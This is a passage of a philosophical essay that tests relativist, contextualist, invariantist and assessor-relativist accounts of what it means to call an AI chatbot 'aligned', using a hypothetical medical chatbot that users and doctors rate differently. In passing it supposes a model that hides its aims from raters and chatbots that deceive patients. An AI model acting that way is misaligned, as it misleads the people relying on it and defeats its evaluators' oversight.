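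Boghossian also objects that Harman has to give up a platitude, that the proposition that the Earth moves is true if and only if the Earth moves. Harman answers a similar point from Stich by denying that the platitude covers relative claims. Suppose Jill, on Saturn, says that Harman is moving. He is sitting still relative to his surroundings but moving relative to hers, so he denies that her remark is true only if he is moving relative to his own surroundings. This reply works well if Jill's remark is already relative to a frame, but it is less convincing for a speaker who meant something absolute, which is the case in dispute.

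It is also harder to interpret the patient charitably. People who talked about motion before Galileo were responding to something real, usually movement relative to the ground. Ada similarly uses "aligned" in response to the users' ratings, and she would withdraw her claim if they fell below 75%. But a patient who has read one brochure isn't responding to either panel's ratings, so Harman's second argument gives us no reason to choose the users' 84% over the doctors' 61% when we assign the patient's claim a truth condition.

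### The replacement template

Harman and Boghossian agree that relativism is primarily a claim about the world and only secondarily about language. Boghossian points out that a theory of meaning alone would not establish relativism, because even if all our moral sentences were about codes, there could still be absolute moral facts that our language does not describe. He therefore combines a claim about the facts with a recommendation about how to speak, and calls the result replacement relativism. Its five clauses can be rewritten for "aligned" as follows.

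| Clause | Motion | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| A. Meaning | "The Earth moves" attributes to the Earth a property of moving that involves no frame. | "M is aligned" attributes to M a property of being aligned that involves no evaluator. |
| B. Untruth | Nothing has or can have that property, so no such claim is true. | Nothing has or can have that property, so no plain claim is true. |
| C. Nearest truths | The closest truths have the form "x moves relative to F". | The closest truths have the form "x is aligned for P". |
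| D. Recommendation | People who want to speak truly should make only claims of the second form. | People who want to speak truly should make only relativized claims. |
| E. Limits | No frame is more correct than any other. | The relativist has to state which evaluators may take the place of P. |

The last clause prevents a relativist from reintroducing an absolute standard. Without it, someone could accept the first four clauses and still insist that the centre of the Earth is the only proper frame. For morality and other subjects, Boghossian lets the relativist restrict the choice, though fewer restrictions make the relativism more extreme. Someone might require that P include people who will use the model, or people trained to judge its answers. If the restrictions left only one permissible evaluator, the view would no longer be relativism in any interesting sense.

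Clause B says that plain claims are untrue. According to Boghossian, they could be untrue because they are false, as the error theory holds, or because they are too incomplete to have a truth value, like "Tom is taller than". Other things being equal, he prefers the error theory, because people who have developed a disciplined way of talking about motion or morality have surely managed to make complete claims, even if those claims are false.

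The choice affects Ben as well as Ada. If her claim is false because nothing is aligned, his reply "No, it isn't" seems true. Stephen Finlay's *The Error in the Error Theory* (2008) notes that moral error theorists accept this kind of result. They reject claims that attribute a moral property to something, but allow that some negative claims, such as "Theft is not morally wrong", can be true. This wouldn't help Ben much, because he could just as truly say that N, which his own doctors approve, isn't aligned. He presumably assumes that some models are aligned and that M isn't one of them. Harman mentions another version of error theory, on which a false assumption of this kind leaves both a claim and its denial without a truth value, as many logicians say of "The present King of France is bald". On that version, neither Ada nor Ben has said anything true.

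The error theorist faces a related problem with "misaligned". Boghossian observes that if it is false that slavery is prohibited, it seems to follow that slavery is permitted, which is just as absolute a moral claim. Similarly, if every model must be either aligned or misaligned, an error theorist who denies that M is aligned has to call it misaligned. The error theorist can avoid this by saying that both words attribute properties that nothing has, but then a developer could dismiss every charge of misalignment on the same grounds that the error theorist uses to reject every claim of alignment.

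### Ada's sentence and the patient's

The template fits Ada badly because clause A is false of her. If anyone asked her for whom M was aligned, she would say "for the users, of course". Martin Kusch, in *Boghossian on Epistemological and Moral Relativism*, thinks most people who call an act wrong would just as readily answer "Our morality, of course" if asked which morality they had in mind. Ada's sentence is elliptical in the way that sentences using "to the left of" are, so clause B gives no reason to call it untrue.

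This doesn't make Ada a relativist about alignment. She could believe that an absolute kind of alignment also exists, which neither panel measures, and still use "aligned" in her conversation with Ben as short for "aligned for the users". Boghossian allows that in some domains people's words may already be relational. Someone who also believes that only the relational facts exist is a relativist about the domain.

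Clause A is more plausible for the patient, but then clause B needs an argument. In physics, Einstein's theory provides one, but nobody has made a comparable discovery about alignment. Ada and Ben's test has a place for an evaluator because they designed it that way, and measuring a relation doesn't show that no absolute property exists.

Whether clause B is true also depends on which absolute property the patient means. If the patient uses "M is aligned" to mean that M's answers about drugs are medically correct, the claim can be true or false whatever any panel thinks. If the patient means that M has the right values no matter who is judging, a moral relativist will say that nothing could have that property. The error theory of the patient's claim is then at best as secure as moral relativism, which is far more controversial than the relativity of motion.

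The fact that people apply different standards also doesn't show that the plain claim is untrue. David Velleman's *Foundations for Moral Relativism* compares "wrong" with "tall". There is no such thing as being tall, full stop, because no standard of height applies to every community. Yet we don't normally conclude that everyone who calls somebody tall is mistaken. The lack of a universal standard makes a claim untrue only if the speaker was relying on one.

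Finlay goes further and argues that a speaker can have absolutist beliefs without making absolutist claims. He imagines an ancient mariner who watches two ships, one at anchor and the other adrift, and says that the first has stayed still and the second has moved. Finlay finds it preposterous to call this remark false, even if the mariner would defend absolute motion when questioned. The condition under which the mariner applies "moved" determines the content of his remark, and he applies the word to things that change position relative to his surroundings. His theory of motion is mistaken, but it is separate from what he means by the remark.

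Without a limit, this argument would also vindicate claims that some women were witches. People called women witches in response to real events, such as illness among a woman's enemies, but no one concludes that "witch" meant a woman with sick enemies. Finlay's explanation is that the illness was only evidence of witchcraft. Competent users of the word could imagine a woman who showed all the usual signs but was not a witch, or a witch who showed none of them. He thinks the word "motion", by contrast, applies to change of position relative to a frame, which is not a sign of something further.

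The test gives different results for Ada and the patient. Ada defined alignment as a 75% approval rate, so she can't sensibly wonder whether a model that reached 75% with the users was aligned for them. The patient can easily imagine a model that every panel likes but that is still not aligned, perhaps because it hides its aims or because all the raters missed the same error. For the patient, approval is evidence of alignment, as a sick enemy was evidence of witchcraft. Unlike supernatural powers, hidden aims and overlooked errors are possible. But Finlay's defence of the mariner doesn't turn the patient's sentence into a claim about a panel.

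The same words can therefore be elliptical when Ada uses them and absolute when the patient does. Finlay doubts that moral words split this way, since people who believe in absolute values argue with people who don't inside one moral community, apparently using the same concepts. "Aligned" has a more divided history, because it began as a technical term and then spread to the public. That history also suggests a way for the two uses to share one meaning. Finlay mentions the theory that some words, such as medical and botanical terms, get their meaning from experts, whatever other people believe about them. He rejects it for moral words because there is no recognised group of moral authorities. The theory is more plausible for "aligned". A patient who would say "I mean whatever the engineers mean" has made Ada's claim, even while misunderstanding it, but one who would say "I don't care what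 the engineers mean, I want to know if it's safe" has not.

Kusch defends a third possibility, that ordinary speakers have never taken a side between absolutism and relativism. He thinks people can learn to call things wrong without choosing one, and that those who haven't studied philosophy produce intuitions of both kinds when pressed. Their judgments are incomplete only because they leave this choice open. They are not fragments like "Tom is taller than", and people can still use them to praise and blame. Kusch admits that establishing this would take a large empirical investigation. Establishing the same about patients' use of "aligned" would take one too. If his account also fits patients, the brochure's readers have a workable idea of a model that behaves as it should, but have never asked whether its behaviour could be acceptable to one group and not to another.

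### What the relativized claim still recommends

Even if following clause D helps us speak truly, it may leave us without moral judgments. Someone who says "It was wrong of Paul to steal Mark's car" condemns the theft, but someone who says "In relation to moral code M, it was wrong of Paul to steal Mark's car" seems only to report what follows from the code. Boghossian points out that a person with no inclination to avoid stealing could agree with the second statement. In his view, a relativist who made only claims of that kind would no longer be making moral judgments, only remarks about logic.

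One repair is to add that the speaker accepts the code. Boghossian replies that "relative to code M, which I accept" merely describes the speaker's state of mind. Kusch thinks this underrates acceptance, which includes being disposed to follow the code, persuade others of it and criticise people who break it. He also borrows from Harman a second use of moral words, written in capitals, that relativists can keep. Someone who calls an act "WRONG" expresses approval of a code that forbids it, and so does more than report a state of mind.

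Physics has no such problem, and Boghossian traces the difference to what we relativize to. "Moves relative to F" still describes how things move, because a frame of reference is not an opinion about motion. A moral code, as he understands it, is a set of general claims about right and wrong. "Wrong according to M" therefore describes the content of those claims, much as "phlogiston according to theory T" describes a theory rather than a real substance. And if every plain claim about right and wrong is untrue, so are the claims that make up the code, and it is hard to see why anyone should keep following them. Boghossian later said more generally that it is very hard to take a "genuinely non-absolutist attitude towards the standards themselves".

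A rater pool P falls between a frame and a code. It works like a frame in that "M is aligned for P" reports a count, which stays the same whether or not the raters judged well. But the count is of opinions about which answers are acceptable, and codes consist of opinions too. The hospital cares about the doctors' 61% because it thinks doctors are often right about medical advice. If no judgment that an answer is acceptable could be correct, the figure would be just as accurate but would give the hospital little reason to reject M.

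Ben can accept "M is aligned for the users" without changing his mind about M. The plain claim was meant to recommend the model, but the relativized one doesn't recommend it to him. Finlay's account of moral speech helps explain this difference. People normally leave out a standard when everyone present shares it. Finlay thinks that a speaker who leaves it out when the others don't share it is in effect demanding that they adopt it. When Ada says just "M is aligned", she speaks as though the users' approval settled whether M is aligned. When she adds "for the users", she stops pressing Ben to accept that standard but doesn't withdraw any information about M.

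*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar exchange on purpose. It proposes a safer AI system that would estimate how probable statements are and would have no goals of its own. Its training data would record most text in the form "agent A asserts x", along with the source and date, and would reserve plain factual statements for things like direct measurements and proofs. People who disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true can still agree on whether a particular person said it, so the designers can prepare the data without taking a position on contested claims.

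Like a remark about a moral code, such a record does not itself condemn torture. But Bengio and colleagues also require the system to consider "x is true" as a possible explanation of why somebody asserted x, and to estimate its probability. This raises the original question again for any x whose status is in doubt, and they say that the system is not guaranteed to reach moral truth. Naming the person who made a claim is also different from naming its evaluator. "Ada asserts that M is aligned" identifies Ada, but a system that read it would still have to work out that she was talking about the users.

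The best reply to the objection about lost force is that people can also treat a pool's verdict as evidence. Boghossian's own account of etiquette supplies a model. "It is rude to slurp noodles in our community" looks like sociology, and a visitor from a place where slurping is polite could agree with it. Yet it gives a child at the table a reason to stop, because we all accept a further norm that people should follow the table manners of the place they are in. "N is aligned for the doctors" can work the same way, without recommending anything by itself. A hospital board that already believes it should rely on doctors to judge medical advice gains a reason to buy N when it learns that 79% of N's answers satisfied them.

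The reply creates a problem for a thoroughgoing relativist, because the norm that gives the sentence its force is not relative to anyone. Boghossian argues that, in the case of morality, someone who accepts even one norm of this kind can no longer reject absolute moral facts on the ground that all such facts would be too mysterious to exist or be known. He also thinks that making truth itself relative doesn't help, since the relativist then can't explain either the disagreement or how both sides can be right. A contextualist about "aligned" has less of a problem, and can accept "rely on people who understand the subject" as more than somebody's opinion.

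The force of a relativized claim then depends on what its hearers already believe about the pool. A board that trusts only doctors to judge medical advice has a reason to buy N but not M. A board that trusts patients to judge for themselves has a reason to buy either, though M's 84% from users is a slightly stronger reason than N's 78%.

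## Fixing one evaluator for every use of the word

According to invariantism, one fixed evaluator or standard applies to every use of "aligned", so Ada, Ben and the patient are all talking about approval by the same judge, even though none of them named it. "M is aligned" is then true or false regardless of who says it, and either Ada or Ben is wrong.

The simplest version makes the hospital's doctors the evaluator, but it has to explain why people who have never heard of those doctors would mean "approved by those doctors" when they say "aligned". A statute can name an evaluator for legal purposes, but that wouldn't make it the one ordinary speakers mean. Invariantists therefore need an evaluator whose verdict could matter to everyone. Moral philosophers have looked for such an evaluator to explain "right" and "good", and their proposals can be applied to "aligned" with small changes.

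### An ideal observer

Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that a moral word applies to something if any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Firth's observer perceives everything and knows every non-moral fact. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes his remark that a plausible account of such a being will be "a partial description of God". Applied to the chatbot, the proposal is:

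M is aligned if and only if any ideal observer would approve of how M behaves.

Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, stresses that the observer's approval makes an act right, rather than just detecting that it was already right. The two panels' ratings are only evidence of what the observer would think, and either panel can be mistaken. This suits the patient, because an ideal observer would know about any aims that M hid from the panels.

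The proposal also preserves the dispute between Ada and Ben. Genuine disagreement is often hard to explain on theories that analyze moral claims in terms of somebody's attitudes. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that Firth's theory avoids this problem because it is not only dispositional, meaning that it concerns how a judge would react, but also absolute. Whatever their own attitudes, Ada and Ben make opposite claims about the same observers.

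Critics ask how anyone could find out what the observer would think. Kawall quotes Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, who objects that our estimates of the observer's view will differ just as our own judgments do, leaving us without a common standard. Ada would expect the observer to side with the users, and Ben would expect it to side with the doctors.

Kawall replies that we only need to predict the observer's reactions, and that we can do this without sharing its point of view, just as we can predict what a bat will do without having echolocation. We can improve our predictions by learning the relevant facts and by talking to people who notice biases we miss in ourselves. We can also study people of exceptional moral character, such as Dorothy Day, who set up a house for homeless people in New York during the Great Depression. Kawall thinks these methods can give us knowledge without certainty, as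 in other subjects.

On this account, the doctors' ratings are better evidence about drug interactions, and the users' ratings may be better evidence about whether an answer is easy to follow. A fairer test would teach the users about the drugs, show the doctors how patients understand the answers, and ask both panels to rate M again. Kawall's reply is convincing for plainly dangerous answers but less so for M, because the 23-percentage-point gap between the panels may come from different priorities, which more facts might not change.

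Ideal observers might have different priorities too. Suppose one would approve of M because it answers anxious patients quickly, while another would disapprove because it rarely sends them to a doctor. Then it is false that every ideal observer would approve of M and false that every one would disapprove, so M is neither aligned nor misaligned. If ideal observers disagreed about every model, no model would be aligned or misaligned. Ben-Moshe also cites Thomas Carson, who considers the possibility that ideal observers would agree on only some moral issues. Carson places this possibility between extreme objectivism and extreme relativism.

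Michael Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, tries to secure agreement through shared principles of reason. On his account, an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating in accordance with valid moral principles. One candidate principle is that being able to relieve somebody's pain counts in favour of doing so. All rational creatures who reasoned from such principles would have the same desire. But if no such principle is valid, Smith accepts that every claim that an act is right is strictly false. People could then adopt an error theory or revise their idea of rightness, perhaps in a relativist direction. An invariantist about "aligned" who relies on the agreement of ideal judges similarly risks making every claim that an AI is aligned false.

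### Ourselves under better conditions

David Lewis chose more ordinary judges. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) counts something as a value, roughly, if we would value it under ideal conditions. He then has to explain what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

To value something, for Lewis, is to desire to desire it. López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, illustrates this with his own smoking. He often desired a cigarette but wanted to be rid of the desire, so he did not value smoking. The ideal conditions are the fullest imaginative acquaintance with the thing that is possible for us. Some philosophers would also require awareness of all the relevant non-evaluative facts, but Lewis would not. An invariantist could adapt his theory as follows:

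M is aligned if and only if we would value its behaving as it does if we imagined that behavior as fully as we can.

The panels' approval rates measure something different, since a user may enjoy M's flattering answers and accept them while wishing flattery had less effect. To find out whether something is a value, Lewis proposes putting yourself in the ideal conditions and seeing whether you value it. Raters could get closer to those conditions by following several patients through weeks of taking M's advice, instead of judging single answers. If the users then stopped wanting to want such an adviser, that would be evidence against Ada's claim. But someone can imagine a patient's experience vividly without knowing that two drugs interact, so Lewis's conditions seem less suitable than Firth's for judging medical safety.

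Lewis's explanation of "we" creates a deeper problem for invariantism. In *Hybrid Dispositionalism and the Law*, Marques (2019) quotes the passage where Lewis says whom he means by "we" when he calls something a value. Lewis begins with all mankind. If not everyone shares the disposition, he narrows the group to everyone living now, then to everyone living now except perhaps some "peculiar people on distant islands", then to himself and his listener, and finally to himself alone. He describes his claim as "relative if need be, but absolute otherwise". Nolan (2021) points out in *What Would Lewis Do?* that, in the limiting case, people who talk about what is valuable may be speaking only for themselves.

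Whether Lewis's theory supports invariantism therefore depends on human psychology. Marques thinks it could support invariantism only if nearly everyone would respond alike under ideal conditions. She doubts they would, citing differences in taste, humour and the moral codes of different cultures. Those differences are some evidence against convergence, though people who differ now might still agree after fuller acquaintance.

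Marques also reports a dilemma from the philosopher Andy Egan. If "we" means everybody, there may be no values, since perhaps nothing would produce the right response in everybody. If "we" can mean a smaller group, there will be values for us and values for them, and people who seem to disagree will be talking about different things. Suppose Ada and Ben are both fully acquainted with M, and only Ada values it. If "we" includes both of them, M is not aligned, and a single dissenter could prevent any model from being aligned. López de Sa takes "we" to mean the people disposed to value the thing exactly as the speaker does. Ada and Ben can then both be right, but only because "aligned" picks out a different group for each of them, as contextualists say. Marques defends a form of contextualism about words like "beautiful" and accepts that outcome for them, but an invariantist can't accept it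 for "aligned".

Groups can also change over time. A theory of colour might say that red things are those that look red to normal human beings as they actually are, so ripe tomatoes would still be red if human eyes had developed differently. López de Sa, by contrast, thinks that *The Simpsons* would not have been funny if our sense of humour had been completely different, and that "good" shifts with our dispositions in the same way. Lewis says his theory doesn't quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but that it comes "too close for comfort".

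The choice would matter for "aligned" if people came to value being deceived by their chatbots. A deceptive chatbot would then still be misaligned if "we" means people as they are now, but it would be aligned if "we" means people as they are at that later time. Tying the word to present people would keep the standard from changing as people's values change, but it would not help with Ada and Ben, who are both present people.

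### Humanity as a whole

An invariantist could instead say that M is aligned if humanity as a whole approves of it, without requiring ideal conditions. A survey of a random sample of the world's population would provide evidence of that approval, but the contractors who rated InstructGPT were nothing like such a sample.

The definition also needs a rule for combining people's judgments. If everyone has to approve, a single objector can prevent any model from counting as aligned. If the average approval rate has to reach 75%, there will be a verdict whether or not people agree, which Firth's and Lewis's theories can't guarantee. But that verdict would almost certainly match Ada's, because doctors make up well under 1% of the world's population. If everyone else judged M as the users do, its approval rate would be close to 84% whatever the doctors thought. Ben would object that most of those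 people cannot recognise a dangerous dose, and that counting more of them doesn't correct the mistake.

Adam Smith's impartial spectator combines the idea of humanity with better conditions for judging. As Ben-Moshe explains it, people learn to see themselves through the eyes of others, notice that some of their judges are misinformed or have a personal stake, and so imagine a spectator who has the facts and no stake. Smith calls this spectator "the representative of mankind". The spectator is much closer to an actual person than Firth's observer is, and a careful rater could hope to judge from nearly the same position.

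Yet Adam Smith also thought that some standards properly differ between countries. Manners that seemed polite in Russia would seem rude at the French court. Ben-Moshe therefore proposes two stages of judgment. In the first, a society's own spectator applies its standards fairly and with knowledge of the facts. In the second, a universal spectator considers everyone affected and can condemn the standards themselves, for example where they permit slavery. This second stage limits what a society's standards may allow without requiring all societies to share the same standards.

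A universal spectator would presumably condemn a chatbot that tricked patients into buying useless drugs, but it might let each society decide how bluntly a chatbot should deliver bad news. Societies would then share a standard for fraud but not for bluntness, and "M is aligned" would have the same truth value everywhere only if the verdict on M didn't depend on anything left to each society.

### True for every admissible evaluator

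If qualified judges don't all agree, an invariantist can still use the cases where they do. Logicians developed a method called supervaluation for sentences with names that refer to nothing, and philosophers later applied it to vague words such as "bald". No exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, but some people count as bald wherever anyone could reasonably draw the line. For "aligned", we can consider different evaluators instead of different lines. Let E be the set of admissible evaluators, meaning those that are acceptable ways of filling the missing place. Then:

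- "x is aligned" is true if a_P(x) ≥ 0.75 for every P in E.
- "x is aligned" is false if a_P(x) < 0.75 for every P in E.
- Otherwise, "x is aligned" is indeterminate, or neither true nor false.

Only the lowest and highest approval rates matter. If the users and the doctors are the only members of E, the results are:

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | "x is aligned" |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 78% | 79% | True |
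| K | 55% | 70% | False |
| M | 61% | 84% | Indeterminate |

This is still a kind of invariantism, because the same set E applies to every speaker, but it no longer guarantees that every plain claim is true or false. Ben's claim that "M is not aligned" is indeterminate, like Ada's, because it is true for the doctors and false for the users.

Capraru's shared standard sorted the three models the same way, but he counted both sides' claims as false where it left a model unclassified. Supervaluation also treats compound sentences differently. "Either M is aligned or it isn't" is true for the users and for the doctors, so it is true, although neither half is true by itself. A fourth model, L, might have 70% approval from users and 80% from doctors. Of M and L, the users would pass only M and the doctors only L. "Exactly one of M and L is aligned" would therefore be true for every admissible evaluator,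 but the hospital could not find out which one by any amount of further testing.

Critics of supervaluation find truths like this hard to accept. Defenders can answer that we already talk this way about borderline cases, and that some claims about M are still determinate. For example, both panels rate M above K, so "M is more aligned than K" is true even though "M is aligned" is not.

### Who may judge

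The results depend on who belongs to E. "M is aligned" is false if E contains only the doctors and true if it contains only the users. Adding an evaluator can make a true or false claim indeterminate, but it cannot make an indeterminate claim true or false, because the evaluators who disagreed are still in E.

Suppose someone admits a pool of enthusiasts who accept an answer only if it recommends a herbal remedy. They approve 10% of N's answers and 80% of K's. N now fails with this pool and K passes with it, so the claims about N, K and M are all indeterminate. A single eccentric pool can make almost every plain claim indeterminate if its verdicts differ enough from those of the other pools.

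The invariantist replies that we can exclude some judges for ignorance or inconsistency without excluding anyone for their values. If the enthusiasts think herbs cure pneumonia, they are ignorant of something that matters to the advice. A pool is inconsistent if it accepts an answer on Monday and rejects the same answer on Tuesday without having learned anything new. Adam Smith's objection to judges with a personal stake could supply another test. These tests may also count against the original panels, since many users know little about dosages and some doctors may fear that M will take their patients.

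Ben-Moshe notes that a theory of this kind can't define the right conditions for judging as those that produce the right results, because that would be circular. An invariantist therefore can't use a test that excludes the enthusiasts simply for approving of K.

Suppose the developer teaches the users about drug interactions and their approval of M falls from 84% to 70%. M now fails with both panels, so Ada's claim is false, and the users' ignorance explains why it had looked true. Suppose instead that the informed users still approve 80% of the answers, because they would accept a small risk to avoid a long wait for an appointment. The doctors learn how long patients wait and still approve only 61%, because they think the risk is too high. Neither panel is missing a relevant fact or contradicting itself. The invariantist has no reason to exclude either panel except that panel's values, so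 "M is aligned" remains indeterminate.

Some of the herbal enthusiasts may also be informed and consistent. They may know that the remedies don't work but care more about avoiding manufactured drugs than about getting well. An invariantist could exclude them by requiring judges of health advice to care about patients' health. That requirement is sensible, but it excludes people for their values. It also doesn't settle how much weight judges should give to health when it conflicts with convenience or a patient's freedom to take risks, which is what the informed users and the doctors disagree about.

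## Truth that depends on who is assessing the claim

Contextualists can count both Ada and Ben as right without finding a judge whom everyone must accept, but on their view the two no longer disagree, because Ben's "No, it isn't" doesn't deny anything Ada said. In *Relativism and Disagreement*, the philosopher John MacFarlane (2006) compares such exchanges to one person saying "My name is John" and another replying "My name is not John." Assessor relativists hope to restore the disagreement by giving Ada and Ben a single proposition to disagree about.

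### Signs that they disagree

In *Assessment Sensitivity*, MacFarlane (2014) uses expressions of disagreement, such as "no", "I disagree" and "that's false", to separate "tasty" from ordinary context-dependent words like "local". If someone calls licorice tasty, another person can answer, "I disagree, though it may be tasty to you." But if Abe, thinking of Anchorage, calls a bar local, and Sam, thinking of Savannah, answers, "I disagree, though it may be local to you," Sam seems to have misunderstood.

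"Aligned" behaves like "tasty" on this test, since Ben could well say, "I disagree, though it may be aligned for the users." A second test gives a less clear result. MacFarlane thinks "I agree, but it's not tasty to me" is a terrible reply to someone who calls a food tasty. "I agree, but it isn't aligned for the doctors" is a little awkward, but someone could say it in a meeting without confusing anyone.

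Contextualists sometimes answer that "no" can reject something other than what the speaker asserted. If a stranger says, "Your wife is very beautiful," a man can reply, "No, we're not married," which rejects only the assumption that she is his wife. MacFarlane points out that in disputes about taste the second speaker negates the same sentence the first one used, as Ben does.

Contextualism also makes it harder to explain agreement. MacFarlane imagines that Sam and Sal both like raisins, though each thinks the other doesn't. They seem to agree that raisins are tasty, but they don't agree that raisins are tasty to Sam, or to Sal, or to both. Similarly, Ada and Ben both call N aligned, and we would say they agree about N even if neither had seen the other's panel results. A contextualist could compare this with "Ada and Ben both went to a local bar", where "local" can mean local to each person.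 The comparison works well for "both think N is aligned", but less well for "agree", which suggests that they both accept the same thing.

### One standard for each conversation

Keith DeRose explains how contextualists can still say that two speakers disagree. Writing about the word "know", he borrows David Lewis's image of a conversational scoreboard, which changes as people talk. Two people arguing about whether someone knows something share one scoreboard with a single standard, so each denies what the other asserts. For "aligned", the scoreboard would set one evaluator for both Ada and Ben.

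It is hard to say which evaluator that would be. Capraru's shared standard would require approval by both panels, which makes Ada's claim false, and she knew the doctors' figure when she made it. If Ada and Ben share no standard, neither claim can be true. MacFarlane thinks this second difficulty is manageable, because people may make such claims to establish a standard. Ada would then be proposing the users as the judges, and Ben would be refusing.

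MacFarlane's main objection is that people also disagree across conversations. At ten he used to say that fish sticks were delicious, and he now disagrees with his younger self, whom he can't talk to. An adult who overhears children calling a knock-knock joke funny may think they are wrong, though the children don't know that anyone is listening. He also imagines two research groups that study the same epidemic without knowing about each other. One concludes that it probably spread from birds, and the other that it probably didn't. Someone who reads both reports will say that the groups disagree, and MacFarlane expects both groups to accept this.

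Suppose the developer publishes a report calling M aligned, the hospital publishes one denying it, and neither has read the other's. A journalist might write that the reports conflict, but the developer could reasonably object that it had asked users and the hospital had asked doctors. MacFarlane doesn't expect the epidemic researchers to say that their conclusions are compatible. If test reports name their raters, there is little disagreement that contextualism would fail to explain. Press releases and headlines usually call a model aligned or not aligned without naming the raters, so they are closer to MacFarlane's cases.

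### One proposition with many judges

Relativists get a shared proposition by changing what a proposition's truth depends on. To Kaplan's circumstances, which are ways the world might be, a relativist about "aligned" adds an evaluator:

The proposition that M is aligned is true at ⟨w, P⟩ if and only if a_P(M) ≥ 0.75 in world w.

Ada asserts this proposition and Ben denies it. In the actual world, it is true when P is the users and false when P is the doctors. The linguist Peter Lasersohn proposed a theory of this kind for words like "tasty" and called the added element the judge. As MacFarlane reads him, the situation in which someone says "This is tasty" determines the world, the time and what "this" refers to, while the assessor's situation determines the judge.

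The philosopher Max Kölbel argues for relativism from what he calls faultless disagreement, in which one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. Both beliefs then seem to be true. But a proposition and its negation can't both be true absolutely, so Kölbel concludes that their truth must be relative.

MacFarlane recommends avoiding the phrase "faultless disagreement" because "faultless" has several meanings. If it means "justified", faultless disagreement is common and has nothing to do with relativism. Two people can have good reasons for opposite beliefs about the age of the Earth if one of them has misleading evidence. If it means "true", faultless disagreement is impossible, since no one can coherently say, "I disagree with you, but what you believe is true." To find a more useful meaning, MacFarlane distinguishes the truth of a proposition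 from the accuracy of a particular act of asserting it.

### The speaker's standard or the assessor's

An assertion is accurate, in MacFarlane's sense, if what the speaker asserted is true at the circumstance that matters for judging that assertion. Someone who said "It is night" eight hours ago may have spoken accurately, even though it isn't night now. With "aligned", we also have to decide whose evaluator matters, and there are two ways to do so:

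- According to nonindexical contextualism, an assertion is accurate if the proposition is true in the speaker's world and by the speaker's evaluator.
- According to assessor relativism, an assertion is accurate, as assessed by a particular person, if the proposition is true in the speaker's world and by that person's evaluator.

The first view is "nonindexical" because the speaker's context determines only which evaluator we should use to judge the assertion, not which proposition the sentence expresses.

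For "tasty", the standard is usually the person's own taste in food. For "aligned", it is the panel the person relies on, which is the users for Ada and the doctors for Ben. Given these standards, the four views imply the following about the exchange.

| View | Ada's claim, assessed by Ada | Ada's claim, assessed by Ben | Ben's denial, assessed by Ada | Ben's denial, assessed by Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
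| Ordinary contextualism | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Nonindexical contextualism | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Assessor relativism | Accurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Accurate |
| Invariantism, with the doctors as the fixed evaluator | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Accurate | Accurate |

The two kinds of contextualism give the same scores, but they treat the word "false" differently. On the nonindexical view, Ben can truly say, "What Ada said is false," because he is applying "false" to the proposition they share, and that proposition is false relative to his evaluator. But he must admit that her assertion was accurate. In 2006 MacFarlane called this "faux disagreement". He compared it to saying in daylight that "It is night" is false, which doesn't mean you disagree with someone who said it eight hours earlier.

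By 2014 MacFarlane had come to count it as a real but weak kind of disagreement. Ben couldn't adopt Ada's belief without changing his mind, which is enough to make sense of "I don't believe that." He thinks disputes about taste involve a stronger kind, preclusion of joint accuracy, in which no single assessor can count both claims as accurate. Only the last two rows of the table meet this condition. Assessor relativism still makes the dispute weaker than one about the age of the Earth, because each claim is accurate from the position of the person who made it.

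Relativists can give "faultless" a coherent meaning by using MacFarlane's rule for assertion, which permits people to assert only what is true as assessed from their own position when they speak. Ada and Ben both follow this rule, so neither is at fault in that sense, although each makes a claim that is inaccurate as assessed by the other.

### Must the company withdraw last year's claim?

That rule doesn't distinguish assessor relativism from nonindexical contextualism. When Ada decides whether to call M aligned, she is both the speaker and the assessor, so on both views she has to consult the users. MacFarlane therefore turns to earlier assertions. His second rule requires a person to retract an assertion if the proposition is untrue as assessed from that person's present position. After retracting it, the person no longer has to defend the claim, and others can no longer rely on it.

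Suppose Ada's company announced last year that M was aligned, because 84% of its answers satisfied the users. This year the company replaces the user panel with the doctors, who approve 61% of the same answers. Contextualists of both kinds say the company doesn't have to retract the announcement, because it was true by the evaluator the company used then. Nonindexical contextualists must also say that the company should now call what it announced false. Assessor relativists say the company must retract the announcement.

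Other changes don't separate the views.

| What happens after the announcement | Contextualism of either kind | Assessor relativism |
|---|---|---|
| The company finds a counting error, and the users had really approved only 70% | Withdraw | Withdraw |
| An update makes M worse, and the users now approve 65% | Let it stand | Let it stand |
| The company replaces the users with the doctors, who approve 61% of last year's answers | Let it stand | Withdraw |

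The update makes no difference because the announcement was about M as it was last year. MacFarlane makes the same point with a plate of fresh pasta that somebody calls tasty at noon. Three hours later the pasta has hardened in the sun and attracted flies, but this doesn't affect the accuracy of the earlier remark. In his theory, the context of use determines which flavour we assess, while the context of assessment determines whose taste we judge it by.

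MacFarlane doesn't think retracting an assertion means admitting fault. Suppose you have good evidence that Uncle Jack is coming to lunch, and you tell people so. Aunt Sally then calls to say he has broken his leg. You should take back what you said, but you were reasonable to say it. Similarly, a relativist could say that the company was reasonable to make its announcement but must now withdraw it.

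A complaint from Ben wouldn't be enough to require this. In *Making Sense of Relative Truth*, MacFarlane (2005) rejects the idea of making speakers withdraw claims that are untrue by a challenger's standard. A speaker who gave up some claims to satisfy one critic and others to satisfy another could end up with a set of claims that reflected nobody's point of view. He compares this to a bush pruned by several gardeners with different ideas of how it should look. The company therefore has to answer to the doctors only once it has adopted them as its own evaluator.

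Whether withdrawal seems right, however, depends on why the company changed panels. If it discovered that the users had accepted dangerous advice about doses, it should withdraw the announcement, but an invariantist can explain this just as well by saying that the users were unreliable judges all along. If the company instead stopped selling M to the public and started selling it to hospitals, most people would probably say that M met last year's standard and now fails a different one. Schools don't retract old exam results when they introduce a harder exam. Assessor relativism requires withdrawal in both cases, so the second case counts against it, at least for claims that rest on an agreed test.

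### Experiments on retraction

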